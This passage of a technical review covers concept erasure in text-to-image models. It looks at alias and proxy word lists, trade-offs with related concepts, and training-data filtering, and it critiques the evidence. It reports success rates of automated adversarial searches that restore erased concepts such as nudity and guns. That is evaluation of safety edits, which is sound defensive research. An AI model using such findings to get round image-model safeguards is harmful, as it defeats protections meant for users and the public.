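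$$e_c = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Training therefore also covers the space between the descriptions, but it doesn't go outside that space, apart from a little optional noise. Suppose the list for horses contains "horse" at (1, 0) and "brown horse" at (0.9, 0.2). Every mixture of the two has a first component of at least 0.9, so training never gets near "jockey" at (0.6, 0.8).

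One test erased guns from a model, then ran an automated search for prompts that brought them back. The search succeeded 38 per cent of the time when the erasure did not use the list of descriptions and 2 per cent of the time when it did. With 40 and 50 descriptions, the search succeeded 20 and 22 per cent of the time, so adding descriptions did not steadily improve the erasure.

It may be possible to erase a concept's aliases without listing them. *SHIFT* (2026) changes a flow model's activations along a direction estimated from the name "Snoopy" alone. CLIP's similarity score between the pictures and the name fell from 28.0 to 14.4 for "Snoopy" itself and from 24.6 to 17.0 for the prompt "Charlie Brown's dog". Two other aliases gave similar results. However, all three aliases refer only to Snoopy, and a prompt such as "a beagle on a red doghouse" would be a harder test.

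### A graph of related words

Han, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GrOCE*, build the list from the text encoder's vocabulary. Their program links two words if the similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold, which rises where a word's similarities to its neighbours vary widely. It then takes all the words within two links of the target and spreads a score outwards from the target:

$$s = e^{-\varphi L}\,y$$

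Here $y$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other word, $L$ is the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links, and $\varphi$, set to 3, controls how far the score spreads. Suppose the target "horse" links to "saddle", and "saddle" links equally strongly to "jockey". "Saddle" then scores 0.35 and "jockey" 0.23, although "jockey" has no direct link to "horse". "Horse" scores only 0.28, because words with more links receive more of the score.

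The program groups the eight highest-scoring words with the target in a cluster. When a user types a prompt, the program measures how strongly each word relates to the cluster and deletes the words that score above a second threshold. The unchanged model then generates a picture from the remaining words.

After GrOCE erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for his name fell from 28.6 to 16.9, compared with 25.2 after Kumari and colleagues' concept ablation. Pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu matched the unedited model's exactly, as expected if the program deleted nothing from those prompts. When Han and colleagues left out the step that selects the cluster, the pictures of these other characters changed beyond recognition. The test prompts were templates built around the characters' names, so the scores are little evidence of how GrOCE handles indirect prompts.

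GrOCE chooses which words to suppress largely by rank, so the eighth word joins the cluster and the ninth does not, regardless of meaning. In the researchers' illustration, the cluster for "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda", which are both instances of the concept. Proxies are less likely to qualify, because the graph uses embedding similarity, which He and colleagues found predicts trigger words less well than caption counts. If "jockey" did join the cluster for "horse", the program could delete the rider from the user's request along with the horse.

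### Ranking words by the pictures they produce

In *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) rank words by their effect on the picture. For each word in the vocabulary, their method, PARSE, compares the network's noise estimates with and without a prompt such as "a photo of [word]". The difference shows how the word steers the picture. Words that steer it in much the same way as the target become candidate proxies.

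CLIP then checks stored pictures for each candidate, and the word stays on the erase list only if its pictures consistently show the target. When the target is "apple", the word "fruit" ranks high but fails this check because many pictures of fruit contain no apples. The rest of the vocabulary, around 40,000 words, goes on a retain list. Building the index takes about five hours on eight GPUs. Ranking the words for a new target then takes seven seconds.

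PARSE comes close to testing directly for proxies, because it chooses which words to erase based on the images the model generates from them. But it does not distinguish proxies from aliases. If nearly every picture of a jockey contains a horse, PARSE adds "jockey" to the erase list along with "stallion", even though only "jockey" has another meaning to preserve.

The next step is meant to protect such meanings. PARSE finds the directions that the erased words occupy in the cross-attention values, removes whatever those directions share with the retained words, and deletes only the remainder. Suppose the pairs of numbers in the earlier worked example are values, with "horse" and "jockey" on the erase list and "rider" on the retain list. After PARSE sets aside the direction of "rider", only the direction of "horse" is left to delete. "Jockey" goes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8) and keeps a horse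 signal of 0.4, as it would if it weren't on the erase list.

The retain list also has to be much less strict in practice than it sounds, because the values have several hundred independent directions and 40,000 words would probably occupy all of them. Protecting every word exactly would then leave no direction to erase.

After PARSE erased "garbage truck", prompts containing the name never produced one. A search for embeddings that restored the target succeeded 9 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent after ESD and 92 per cent after UCE. Most of the gain seems to come from the word list. With the method's other steps but no word list, prompts containing the name still produced garbage trucks 52 per cent of the time.

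Saha and colleagues acknowledge that working with single vocabulary items limits the method for concepts that depend on several words or on context. With "videogame, plumber", for example, neither word gets on the list if neither reliably produces Mario by itself.

### Siblings as a boundary

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on where an erasure should stop. It marks the limits of a target with sibling concepts, which belong to the same category as the target but cannot be examples of it. Dogs and lions are siblings of cats, but a kitten is not, because it is a cat. One sibling replaces the target, and others go on the preserve list.

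Zhang and colleagues compared different kinds of replacement for ten target concepts, keeping the rest of the method fixed. Replacements that overlapped with the target, such as "house cat" for "cat", reduced the response to the target by only 4 per cent. Unrelated replacements, such as "chair", reduced it by 25 per cent but also reduced the response to nearby concepts by 4.5 per cent. Sibling concepts reduced the response to the target by 16 per cent and to nearby concepts by 2.3 per cent, which the researchers judged the best compromise.

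A language model proposes the siblings, and SELECT filters them using words associated with the target. For blood, these include "red", "wound" and "stain", which the researchers say can bring back blood-like stains after an erasure. A second language model estimates how strongly each candidate is associated with these words, and SELECT discards the most strongly associated ones. From the rest, it chooses the one that reads most naturally in the target's place. For example, "cat" becomes "dog", while raccoons, lions, tigers, bears and wolves go on the preserve list.

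SELECT can supply these choices to several existing erasure methods. With SPEED, one of these methods, a classifier recognised the target in 0.5 per cent of pictures from prompts that named it, averaged over nine objects. The figure was 35.6 per cent when the replacement was always "ground". For prompts that used synonyms and variants, the figures were 7.6 and 44.1 per cent. SPEED also preserved nearby concepts slightly better with SELECT's choices. However, synonyms for "garbage truck" still produced one 22 per cent of the time.

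These results concern names and aliases. SELECT uses proxies to choose a replacement but doesn't add them to the erase list. A jockey is not a sibling of a horse, so "jockey" goes on neither list. The boundary separates horses from donkeys but doesn't determine what should happen to things that usually appear with horses.

Siblings also become harder to use when there are many targets. If a developer erases a hundred celebrities, a suitable sibling for one may be another celebrity being erased. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a fixed preserve list in their large tests on celebrities and artists.

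### Pictures as targets

Li, Xu and colleagues use pictures of the target to make erasure less dependent on wording. In their method, Co-Erasing, the original model generates up to 200 pictures of the target, and training uses ESD's formula with a picture and the name together. On the nudity prompts, the failure rate fell to 0.85 per cent, compared with 20.4 per cent for the single word and 3.4 per cent for ten words. The difference between the two lowest rates is small, however, as they fit one and four failures out of 118 prompts.

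A picture also contains things nobody wants to erase, such as the trees around a church. Co-Erasing uses the target's name to pick out the relevant parts, such as the church's cross and Gothic windows. Without this step, the nudity failure rate was 4.3 per cent and unrelated pictures were noticeably worse.

Co-Erasing can still damage concepts that should be preserved. In the tests in *Beyond Text Prompts*, using it to erase guns reduced the preservation score for cameras from 93 to 40 per cent and for umbrellas from 96 to 56 per cent. TICoE, which combines its descriptions with pictures processed at several sizes, kept these scores at 92 and 96 per cent. Its training formula contains only an erasure term, so it isn't obvious why it preserves cameras so well. Ordinary gun prompts never produced a gun after TICoE, but did so 2 per cent of the time after ESD and 8 per cent after UCE.

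*VisualErase* shows the model what should remain. Each training example is a pair of pictures, one with the target and one that an image editor has altered to remove it. A painting in Van Gogh's style becomes a realistic picture of the same scene, for instance, and a celebrity's face becomes an invented one. Training starts with a noisy version of the first picture, $z_t$, and sets the noise estimate so that denoising leads to the second, $z^{\text{ref}}$:

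$$\epsilon^{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ scale the picture and the noise at step $t$. Suppose they are 0.8 and 0.6, one point has the value 2 in the original picture and 1 in the edited one, and the added noise is 0.5. The noisy value is then 1.9. A noise estimate of 0.5 would recover the original value of 2, so the model learns to estimate 1.83 instead, which gives the edited value of 1.

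The model is trained to do this with both the picture's prompt and a blank prompt. A separate term keeps the model's behaviour on the edited pictures unchanged, so the method treats whatever remains in them as content to preserve.

This could suit proxies well, because a pair for "horse" could show the same jockey with and without a horse, which ordinary training data rarely do. But *VisualErase* covers only Van Gogh's style, Taylor Swift and nudity, and does not report ordinary proxies such as "starry night" separately. It also replaces the finite list of words with a finite set of pictures, which for Van Gogh was 1,000 pairs made from 100 originals. Making the pairs also requires a detector or editor that can recognise the target.

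### Searching for whatever still works

RECE, AdvUnlearn and STEREO automatically search for inputs that still restore the erased concept, remove their effect and repeat the process. RECE does this with direct calculations like UCE's. AdvUnlearn makes the search part of training, and STEREO alternates searches with further erasure. In Saha and colleagues' tests, prompts that named Van Gogh produced his style 65 per cent of the time after erasure with UCE and 18 per cent after erasure with RECE.

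*VisualErase* compares all three methods with ESD, whose training uses only the name. The middle column of the table gives the result of the most successful of six searches for text or embeddings that restore the style. The last column gives the result of a search that uses no text.

| Van Gogh's style recovered (%) | Prompts with his name | Best text-based search | Search without text |
|---|---|---|---|
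| Unedited | 76 | 96 | 76 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| *VisualErase* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against AdvUnlearn, five of the six text-based searches succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time, but the sixth succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Protection against one kind of search may therefore not extend to another. The last column suggests that most of these models can still produce the style even when text rarely triggers it.

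Ordinary users don't run such searches, so the searches' success rate is a poor guide to how often "jockey" will produce a horse. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary indirect prompts and found that STEREO left an average recovery rate of only 3.5 per cent across five objects. This is good evidence that repeated search can reach proxies that nobody listed. However, the search selects inputs because they restore the target, even if they also have a legitimate use, and STEREO severely damaged neighbouring concepts.

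PARSE searches repeatedly for proxies, but it expands the set of directions it erases only if a large enough part of the new direction lies outside both those already erased and those of the retained words. This protects neighbouring concepts, but it can also leave a proxy unerased after the search has found it.

### The next correlate

Even after "jockey" is added to the erase list, "saddle" and "racetrack" may still produce horses. Similarly, a bank that is banned from using postcodes in lending decisions can still use other correlates of a protected trait. But the bank retrains its program after each ban, which can increase the weight on another correlate, whereas erasing "jockey" should not make the image model rely more on "racetrack".

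A word list can at most guarantee how the model responds to the words on it, and only if the method enforces the list exactly. For everything else, the developer has to rely on test results.

Regulators and developers both have to decide when to stop removing proxies, because proxies can also carry other information. A postcode can indicate flood risk, and a "racetrack" may be for cars. An automatic ranking can order such words by how strongly they suggest a horse, but someone still has to choose how much of their ordinary meaning to give up.

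## The cost to related concepts

Adding "jockey" to the erase list for horses will probably make the model worse at generating jockeys. It may also make the model worse at generating donkeys, which weren't on the list. Wang and colleagues argue that the damage to donkeys is unavoidable because the model's internal responses to horses and donkeys overlap. Their comparison of existing methods is good evidence that current methods trade leakage of the erased concept against damage to related ones, but their mathematical proof relies on steps that are hard to accept.

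### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, with 13 methods. Some of their prompts named the erased concept, a related concept or something unrelated, such as a cactus. Other prompts were indirect and used words associated with the erased concept without naming it, such as "moat" and "drawbridge" for castles. These were the words most strongly associated with the concept in LAION captions that name it.

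A CLIP-based classifier gave each picture one of 65 labels. The last column of the table shows how often prompts for neighbouring concepts produced the correct concept, as a percentage of the unedited model's rate. All figures are averages over the five targets.

| Method | Target from prompts that name it (%) | Target from indirect prompts (%) | Neighbour accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100 | 58.7 | 100 |
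| UCE | 19.4 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 17.4 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 19.3 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 0.4 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 0.6 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 0.2 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method both removed the target from more than 90 per cent of the pictures generated from prompts that named it and kept more than 80 per cent of neighbour accuracy. TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, came closest, removing the target from 94 per cent of those pictures and keeping 76 per cent of neighbour accuracy.

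A good part of the damage to neighbouring concepts comes from the choice of method. STEREO nearly eliminated leakage but lost most of the accuracy on neighbouring concepts, while SLD and RECE leaked no more and kept about three times as much of that accuracy. SEOT, which alters the prompt's embeddings during generation, preserved neighbouring concepts far better than STEREO but leaked more. UCE leaked less than half as much as SEOT and kept slightly more neighbour accuracy.

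Overlap between concepts can't explain all of STEREO's damage, because after STEREO erased horses, the model kept only 27 per cent of its accuracy on the unrelated concepts.

The averages also combine very different targets. Before any erasure, indirect prompts produced a cat 96 per cent of the time but a castle only 9.5 per cent of the time, so there was little castle leakage to prevent. The 65 labels don't include jockeys or racetracks, so the results for "a jockey at the racetrack" show whether the image still contains a horse but not whether it still contains a jockey.

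### Measuring overlap

To explain the damage, Wang and colleagues compare activations. For each prompt $p$, they record the output of one cross-attention layer in the middle of the network, halfway through denoising, and average it over the picture. This gives one vector, $\Phi(p)$. The vectors of all prompts that produce a concept $c$ make up its region $R_c$, and $R_c^{(\rho)}$ is the same region widened by a distance $\rho$. The overlap coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its widened region that other concepts also occupy:

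$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \ne u} R_c^{(\rho)}\big)}{\text{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}$$

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from 50 prompts per concept. A horse vector counts as shared if a neighbouring concept's vector is as close to it as horse vectors typically are to each other. For horses, 81 per cent of the vectors are shared.

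In the next table, displacement is the average distance that STEREO's edit moved the activations for neighbour prompts. The proof below uses the last column.

| Target | $\kappa$ | Neighbour accuracy kept by STEREO (%) | Displacement | Fitted $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 75.9 | 0.0035 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 234.2 | 0.0032 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 233.4 | 0.0034 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 240.9 | 0.0033 |
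| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 257.0 | 0.0034 |

Damage rises with overlap, as Wang and colleagues predict. They found that it also rose, but much more gently, across snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, whose $\kappa$ ranges from 0.37 to 0.83. Averaged over four methods, retained neighbour accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent for snakes to 58.8 per cent for cars.

Many of these "neighbours" are instances of the target, as puppies are of dogs. The other neighbours of dogs are labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, so STEREO's 1.8 per cent means that it erased dogs thoroughly, and ESD's 93.5 per cent means that it failed to erase most breeds. Mares alone cover 78 per cent of the horse vectors, compared with 41 per cent for donkeys and 30 per cent for zebras, so much of the measured overlap is between horses and a kind of horse. The neighbours of snakes, fish, trees and cars are also all kinds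 of the target.

Cats and castles make a fairer comparison. The neighbours of cats are lynxes, leopards, tigers, cheetahs and kittens, and only kittens are plainly cats. The overlap for cats is nearly three times that for castles, yet STEREO kept 27.6 per cent of neighbour accuracy for cats and 32.0 per cent for castles. The activation displacements differ much more than these accuracy figures, so overlap seems to predict how far activations move, but it is a poorer guide to neighbour accuracy.

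### Deriving a minimum of damage

Wang and colleagues call an erasure $\varepsilon$-robust if the edited model shows the target with probability at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible prompt. The preservation error, $\gamma$, is an upper bound on how far the edit moves $\Phi(p)$ on average over prompts for all other concepts, and a developer wants both $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ to be small.

The proof assumes that generation is smooth, so the probability of showing the target changes by at most $L$ times the distance the activations move. It also assumes that a robust erasure must move every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta$.

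Take a prompt that always produced a horse. Its probability $g(p)$ was 1 before the edit, and the new probability $g'(p)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Smoothness then gives

$$1-\varepsilon \;\le\; |g(p)-g'(p)| \;\le\; L\,\|\Phi'(p)-\Phi(p)\|$$

where $\Phi'$ is the activation after the edit. The activation must therefore move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, which supplies a value for $\Delta$.

Wang and colleagues next take it that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the overlap, and that these activations must move by $\Delta$ as well. The remaining prompts can't move by less than zero, so the average is at least $\kappa\Delta$:

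$$\gamma \;\ge\; \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

If the erased concept overlaps at all with related concepts, a method cannot erase it perfectly and also preserve them perfectly. For methods between these extremes, the formula describes a tradeoff in which reducing leakage displaces related concepts more, and the added displacement is larger for targets with more overlap.

The bound applies directly to activations, not pictures. Smoothness limits how much a picture can change when activations move a given distance, but it doesn't require the picture to change, so the activations for a donkey could move by the full $\gamma$ and still produce a picture of a donkey.

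### The numbers for horses

For horses, $\kappa$ is 0.81. Wang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.035, STEREO's average leakage. With $L = 0.0034$, the minimum displacement is

$$\frac{0.81 \times 0.965}{0.0034} \approx 230$$

and the measured displacement is 233. This match is no test of the theory, because Wang and colleagues got $L$ by putting the measured displacement into the bound and solving for $L$. Any displacement would have matched.

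The paper's evidence is that nearly the same $L$ fits all five targets. STEREO's values differ by only 7.8 per cent, while those of the other four methods measured differ by 24 to 57 per cent. But this agreement depends on taking $\kappa$ from the middle layer and the displacement from a later one. With the later layer's own $\kappa$, the fitted $L$ ranges from about 0.0015 for cats to 0.0050 for castles. The estimate of $\kappa$ for castles is also unstable, at 0.77 at step 10 of 50 and 0.27 halfway through denoising.

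A fairer test uses an $L$ that doesn't come from the bound. Wang and colleagues changed the wording of prompts in the unedited model and compared the change in activations with the change in the pictures, which gave an $L$ of about 0.174 at the middle layer. With this $L$, the minimum displacement for horses is 4.5. STEREO moved the neighbours by about 9 at that layer, so the bound holds, but a method could move them about half as far without violating it.

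Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.035 also favors the theory, because that figure is an average and robustness must hold for every prompt. If even one prompt still reliably produced a horse, $\varepsilon$ would be 1 and the bound would be zero.

### Does overlap force the damage?

Smoothness also applies to the unedited model. That model generates a horse with probability 1 from a horse prompt and probability 0 from a plain donkey prompt, so the two prompts' activations must be at least $1/L$ apart. Plain donkey prompts can therefore fall in the widened margin around the horse region, but never in the region itself.

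An edit could give each horse prompt the activations of the matching donkey prompt and leave every donkey prompt unchanged. This would erase the horses and move their activations far enough to satisfy both assumptions, without moving any donkey activations. Wang and colleagues rule it out only by extending the minimum displacement from the horse region to the margin "by continuity". But continuity only means that activations very close together move by similar amounts, and these are at least $1/L$ apart.

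The argument is stronger for proxies than for neighbours. The prompt "A jockey at the racetrack" produces a horse, so its activations are in the horse region and a robust erasure has to change them. But only the horse in the picture has to change, and the proof does not imply that the jockey must disappear too.

Another gap is that $\kappa$ is a share of the horse region, while the proof requires the share of *other concepts' prompts* that fall in the overlap. Suppose the horse region has a volume of 1, all the other regions together have a volume of 10, and the overlap has a volume of 0.81. Then $\kappa$ is 0.81, but the overlap contains only 0.081 of the others' volume. Wang and colleagues separately assume the larger share and say that it holds if prompts are spread evenly over their regions. In this example, even spreading would give 0.081 and a bound ten times lower.

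The choice of layer also matters. Averaging one layer's output over the whole picture discards most of what the network computes, and the model clearly has enough information to draw horses and donkeys differently. An edit to a later layer could remove the horse without changing $\Phi(p)$. Wang and colleagues allow for this by letting $L$ account for changes elsewhere in the network. But $L$ then depends on the edit, and the minimum would be very low for a well-designed edit with a large $L$. At the later layer where they measured displacement, cats even overlap slightly less than castles.

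For classifiers, Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *SCOPE* that when an edit applies the same linear map to every input's activations, the overlap sets a minimum on the damage to retained classes. For example, suppose the classes to forget differ only in the first of two activations, and the score for a retained class is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Deleting the first activation changes that score by 0.6 times the activation's value. If that value has a mean square of 1, the average squared error is 0.36, and no linear map that removes the difference between the classes to forget can make the error smaller.

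The minimum error on retained inputs disappears if the edit depends on the input. Cai and colleagues add a gate that deletes the first activation only when the classifier's scores indicate a class it should forget. A perfect gate would leave retained inputs untouched, so the edit would cause no error on them. With a real gate, the damage depends on how often retained inputs are misclassified as ones to forget. Overlap therefore forces damage when the edit doesn't distinguish between retained and forgotten inputs. Similarly, information shared between two labels limits what an edit to activations can keep.

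An image model would need a gate that activates when a prompt will produce a horse without naming one, such as "a jockey at the racetrack". SPM's gate compares the prompt with the target's name, so it is likely to miss many such prompts. SLD's correction depends on the half-finished picture, which should help, and SLD leaked least in the comparison. But at its strongest preset, which Wang and colleagues used, SLD lost 41 per cent of neighbour accuracy, so making the correction conditional isn't enough by itself to protect related concepts.

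There is also experimental evidence that overlap increases collateral damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the unlearning method fixed and varies how entangled the model is. At equal forgetting, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much of the ability they were meant to keep as the most entangled ones did under two methods, including RMU. Under a third method, the most entangled models lost only 1.3 times as much as the least entangled. The experiment varied entanglement by changing how the models were trained, which may have altered other properties too. Even so, its results are better evidence of a cause than a correlation across five targets.

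### Similar objects and similar artists

Wang and colleagues erased only objects. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) also covers artists' styles. Its benchmark, EraseBench, has over 100 concepts, grouped by how they relate to the erased concept. Some are similar objects, such as tigers for cats, or similar artists, such as Cézanne for Van Gogh. Others are pairs that people usually mention together, such as the sun and the moon. The table shows how often a classifier recognised each concept when the prompt named it.

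| Recognised (%) | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists | Partner of an erased concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

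UCE again preserved similar objects best and erased target objects least. Among the other four methods, stronger erasure didn't always do more harm to similar objects. Receler and AdvUnlearn removed the target far more thoroughly than ESD did, but all four reduced recognition of similar objects by almost the same amount.

Erasure degraded related artists' styles more than related objects. After erasure with Receler or AdvUnlearn, the classifier recognised fewer than half as many of the similar artists as before. Erasing Degas, for instance, visibly changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt. The difference would make sense if styles share brushwork and colours more than animals share bodies, but the classifier was also less reliable on styles to begin with.

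Of these results, the last column comes closest to testing proxies. "Sun" and "moon" have separate meanings but often occur together. Erasing one also damaged the other, which was not on the erase list. This happened with every method, though the damage was slight with UCE.

Erasure can also reduce the quality of pictures of related concepts. After MACE erased cats, a prompt for a tiger on a rocky outcrop produced the scenery without the animal. In other cases the animal appeared with misplaced limbs or blurred details. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures of concepts that erasure should have left intact, and generally preferred the unedited model's pictures, even to those from UCE.

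Amara and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage by adding similar concepts to the preserve list. When they erased cats and preserved tigers and panthers, pictures of the preserved animals improved but didn't fully recover. As they added more such animals, the model gradually began generating cats again. This is direct evidence of a trade-off between erasing a concept and preserving similar ones, since only the preserve list changed.

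Erasing a target's paraphrases along with its name can do less harm to related concepts than erasing the name alone. In one experiment, pictures of similar objects scored 78.3 per cent for freedom from visible flaws when both were erased, compared with 71.9 per cent when only the name was. Erasing unrelated targets as well gave no such benefit.

### Results that seem to ease the trade-off

Several methods from 2026 preserve close neighbours better. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased one dog breed or kind of flower and tested the others. These are neighbours in the strict sense, since a beagle isn't an instance of a bluetick coonhound. Their method weakens the target's directions in the embeddings and restores what the neighbours share with it. It then finds the parts of the picture that still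 attend to the target and sets the activations there to zero.

When the erased target was one of two breeds or two flowers, the model kept 76 to 84 per cent of its accuracy on related concepts, and the target appeared in 0 to 16 per cent of pictures. For the flower alpine sea holly, the model kept 82 per cent of that accuracy and the target never appeared. On average, no method in Wang and colleagues' comparison combined such strong erasure with more than 80 per cent of accuracy on related concepts. SLD did almost as well on alpine sea holly but kept only 57 per cent for one of the breeds, so results from a single target can overstate how well a method works.

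AdaVD subtracts from each token's cross-attention value the part that points in the target's direction, which can also alter related concepts. Suppose Snoopy's value is (1, 1), where the first number is specific to Snoopy and the second is common to cartoon characters, and Mickey Mouse's is (0, 1). Erasing Snoopy at full strength changes Snoopy's value to (0, 0) but also changes Mickey's to (−0.5, 0.5). CARE, a later method from *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026), tries to remove only what distinguishes the target.

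CARE uses a small set of concepts to preserve and gives less weight to the directions they occupy. With Mickey as the only preserved concept and the method's usual setting, the direction to remove becomes (3, 1) instead of (1, 1). Mickey moves to (−0.3, 0.9), less than half as far as before, and Snoopy moves to (−0.2, 0.6). Part of Snoopy's cartoon component survives, as intended.

When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy with CARE, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.5 to 19.4, slightly lower than with AdaVD. Pictures of Mickey, SpongeBob, Pikachu and dogs also stayed closer to the unedited model's than with AdaVD. But when Snoopy and Mickey were erased together, CARE removed Mickey less completely, leaving his score at 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

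In *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) consider preserving close peers a problem that existing methods haven't solved. In their example, a model that has erased Barack Obama should still be able to generate Will Smith. Their training pushes the target's attention keys and values away from the originals, but makes them keep at least 40 per cent of their original similarity to a general concept such as "person". On celebrities and artists' styles, this balanced erasing the target and preserving 50 of its peers better than seven earlier methods did.

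Chatthee and colleagues' method changes ordinary pictures far less than STEREO does, but its erasure is easier to undo. On a measure of difference from the original model, their method scored 1.4 and STEREO scored 139. After nudity was erased, an automated search for prompts restored it 83 per cent of the time with their method and 8 per cent with STEREO. In a second kind of search, the rates were 20 and 4 per cent.

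TICoE, which Li and colleagues train on mixtures of descriptions and pictures, also seems to preserve closely related concepts. After TICoE erased the tench, a freshwater fish, the model generated goldfish correctly 96 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent before the edit, 76 per cent after ESD and 60 per cent after UCE. But Li and colleagues tested only a few related concepts, which they chose themselves.

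These results weaken the claim that erasing a concept must degrade closely related ones, at least when the prompt names the target. They provide much less evidence about leakage, because none of the four papers reports a test on prompts built from context words in captions, like those Wang and colleagues used. A method that erases horses could therefore preserve donkeys very well and still generate a horse whenever a prompt mentions a jockey.

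There is little evidence on newer models. Wang and colleagues tested ESD on three targets in Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX. When cats were erased, neighbouring concepts kept 91 per cent of their accuracy in Stable Diffusion XL but only 38 per cent in FLUX, although unrelated concepts in FLUX were almost unharmed. Overlap can't yet explain the difference, because the estimate of $\kappa$ for FLUX is close to 1 even for unrelated concepts such as an aeroplane and a teapot. The embeddings from FLUX's text encoder showed no overlap for any of the targets, so the damage probably arises in the network that generates the image.

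The choice of method may explain some of the effect on related concepts. In a preliminary test on FLUX with Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse, Chatthee and colleagues found that ESD and their own method both removed the target almost completely, but on their measure of difference from the original model, ESD scored 1,512 and their method 240.

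## Leaving the concept out of the training data

Instead of editing a model, a developer could filter the target out of the captions, images or documents and train a new model on what remains. Most of the compute goes into training. Gandikota and colleagues put the training of Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data at 150,000 GPU-hours, while UCE edits an existing model in less than a minute. But a thorough filter also handles proxies that nobody has listed. If no training picture shows a horse, training doesn't reward the network for adding one when the caption says "jockey".

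### Choosing what to remove

Checking captions takes little compute, but web captions often leave out what is in the picture. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of horses. The word "horse" is in 600 of the captions, and the other 400 mention only proxies such as jockeys and saddles. A filter that deletes every pair with "horse" in the caption leaves those 400 pictures in the training data. The new model would learn little about the word "horse" but would still learn to draw the animal for "jockey". The developer would have paid for a full training run and still have much the same leak as after editing the name.

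An image classifier can find unlabelled pictures, but it makes mistakes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children in captioned collections. Child-safety groups recommend removing such pictures from data that also contain adult sexual content, because a model can combine two concepts that appear only separately in its training data. The best method used both captions and images and found 94 per cent of the pictures of children, so it would miss six million in a collection that had 100 million of them.

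Creţu and colleagues then trained models from scratch on filtered data, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for the unwanted combination. These models could still produce an image of a child wearing glasses, with only a few more attempts than an unfiltered model needed. The filter also made it harder to get a playground from the prompt "playground", or a young woman from "woman" or "mother". It probably affected playgrounds because so many pictures of them include children.

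Filtering out horses would have a similar drawback. Removing every picture with a horse would break the link between "jockey" and horses, but it would also remove most pictures of jockeys at work. The developer also has to decide whether to remove borderline material, such as carousels, centaurs and chess knights. Creţu and colleagues included paintings and partial views of the body in their definition of a child, because a model might learn a shape from a sculpture and combine it with skin from a photograph.

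A concept left out of the training data can also reach the model through the text encoder. Developers usually reuse an existing encoder and train only the denoising network from scratch. CLIP's vector for "horse", for example, still reflects the pictures paired with that word in CLIP's training data. A denoising network trained without pictures of horses may treat that vector much like the ones for donkeys and mules.

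### Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in late 2022, is the best-known attempt to filter a concept out of an image model's training data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained the model on part of LAION-5B after using a classifier to remove adult content. It also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, a version developed by LAION.

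Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts and counted the pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 such pictures and version 2.0 produced 417. In a similar test, Lu and colleagues counted 743 exposed body parts for version 1.4 and 586 for version 2.1, a fall of only 21 per cent. Editing version 1.4 reduced that count much more, to 123 with ESD-u and 111 with MACE.

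These counts make the filter look worse than it was. More than half of the detections for version 2.1 were armpits, bellies and feet, which also appear in ordinary beach and sports photographs. Stability AI had also loosened the filter by then. The company said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the first filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get pictures of people. It therefore trained version 2.0 further on data from a less aggressive filter, which flagged fewer harmless pictures. Setting the filter's threshold involved the same tradeoff between leakage and collateral damage as editing a model.

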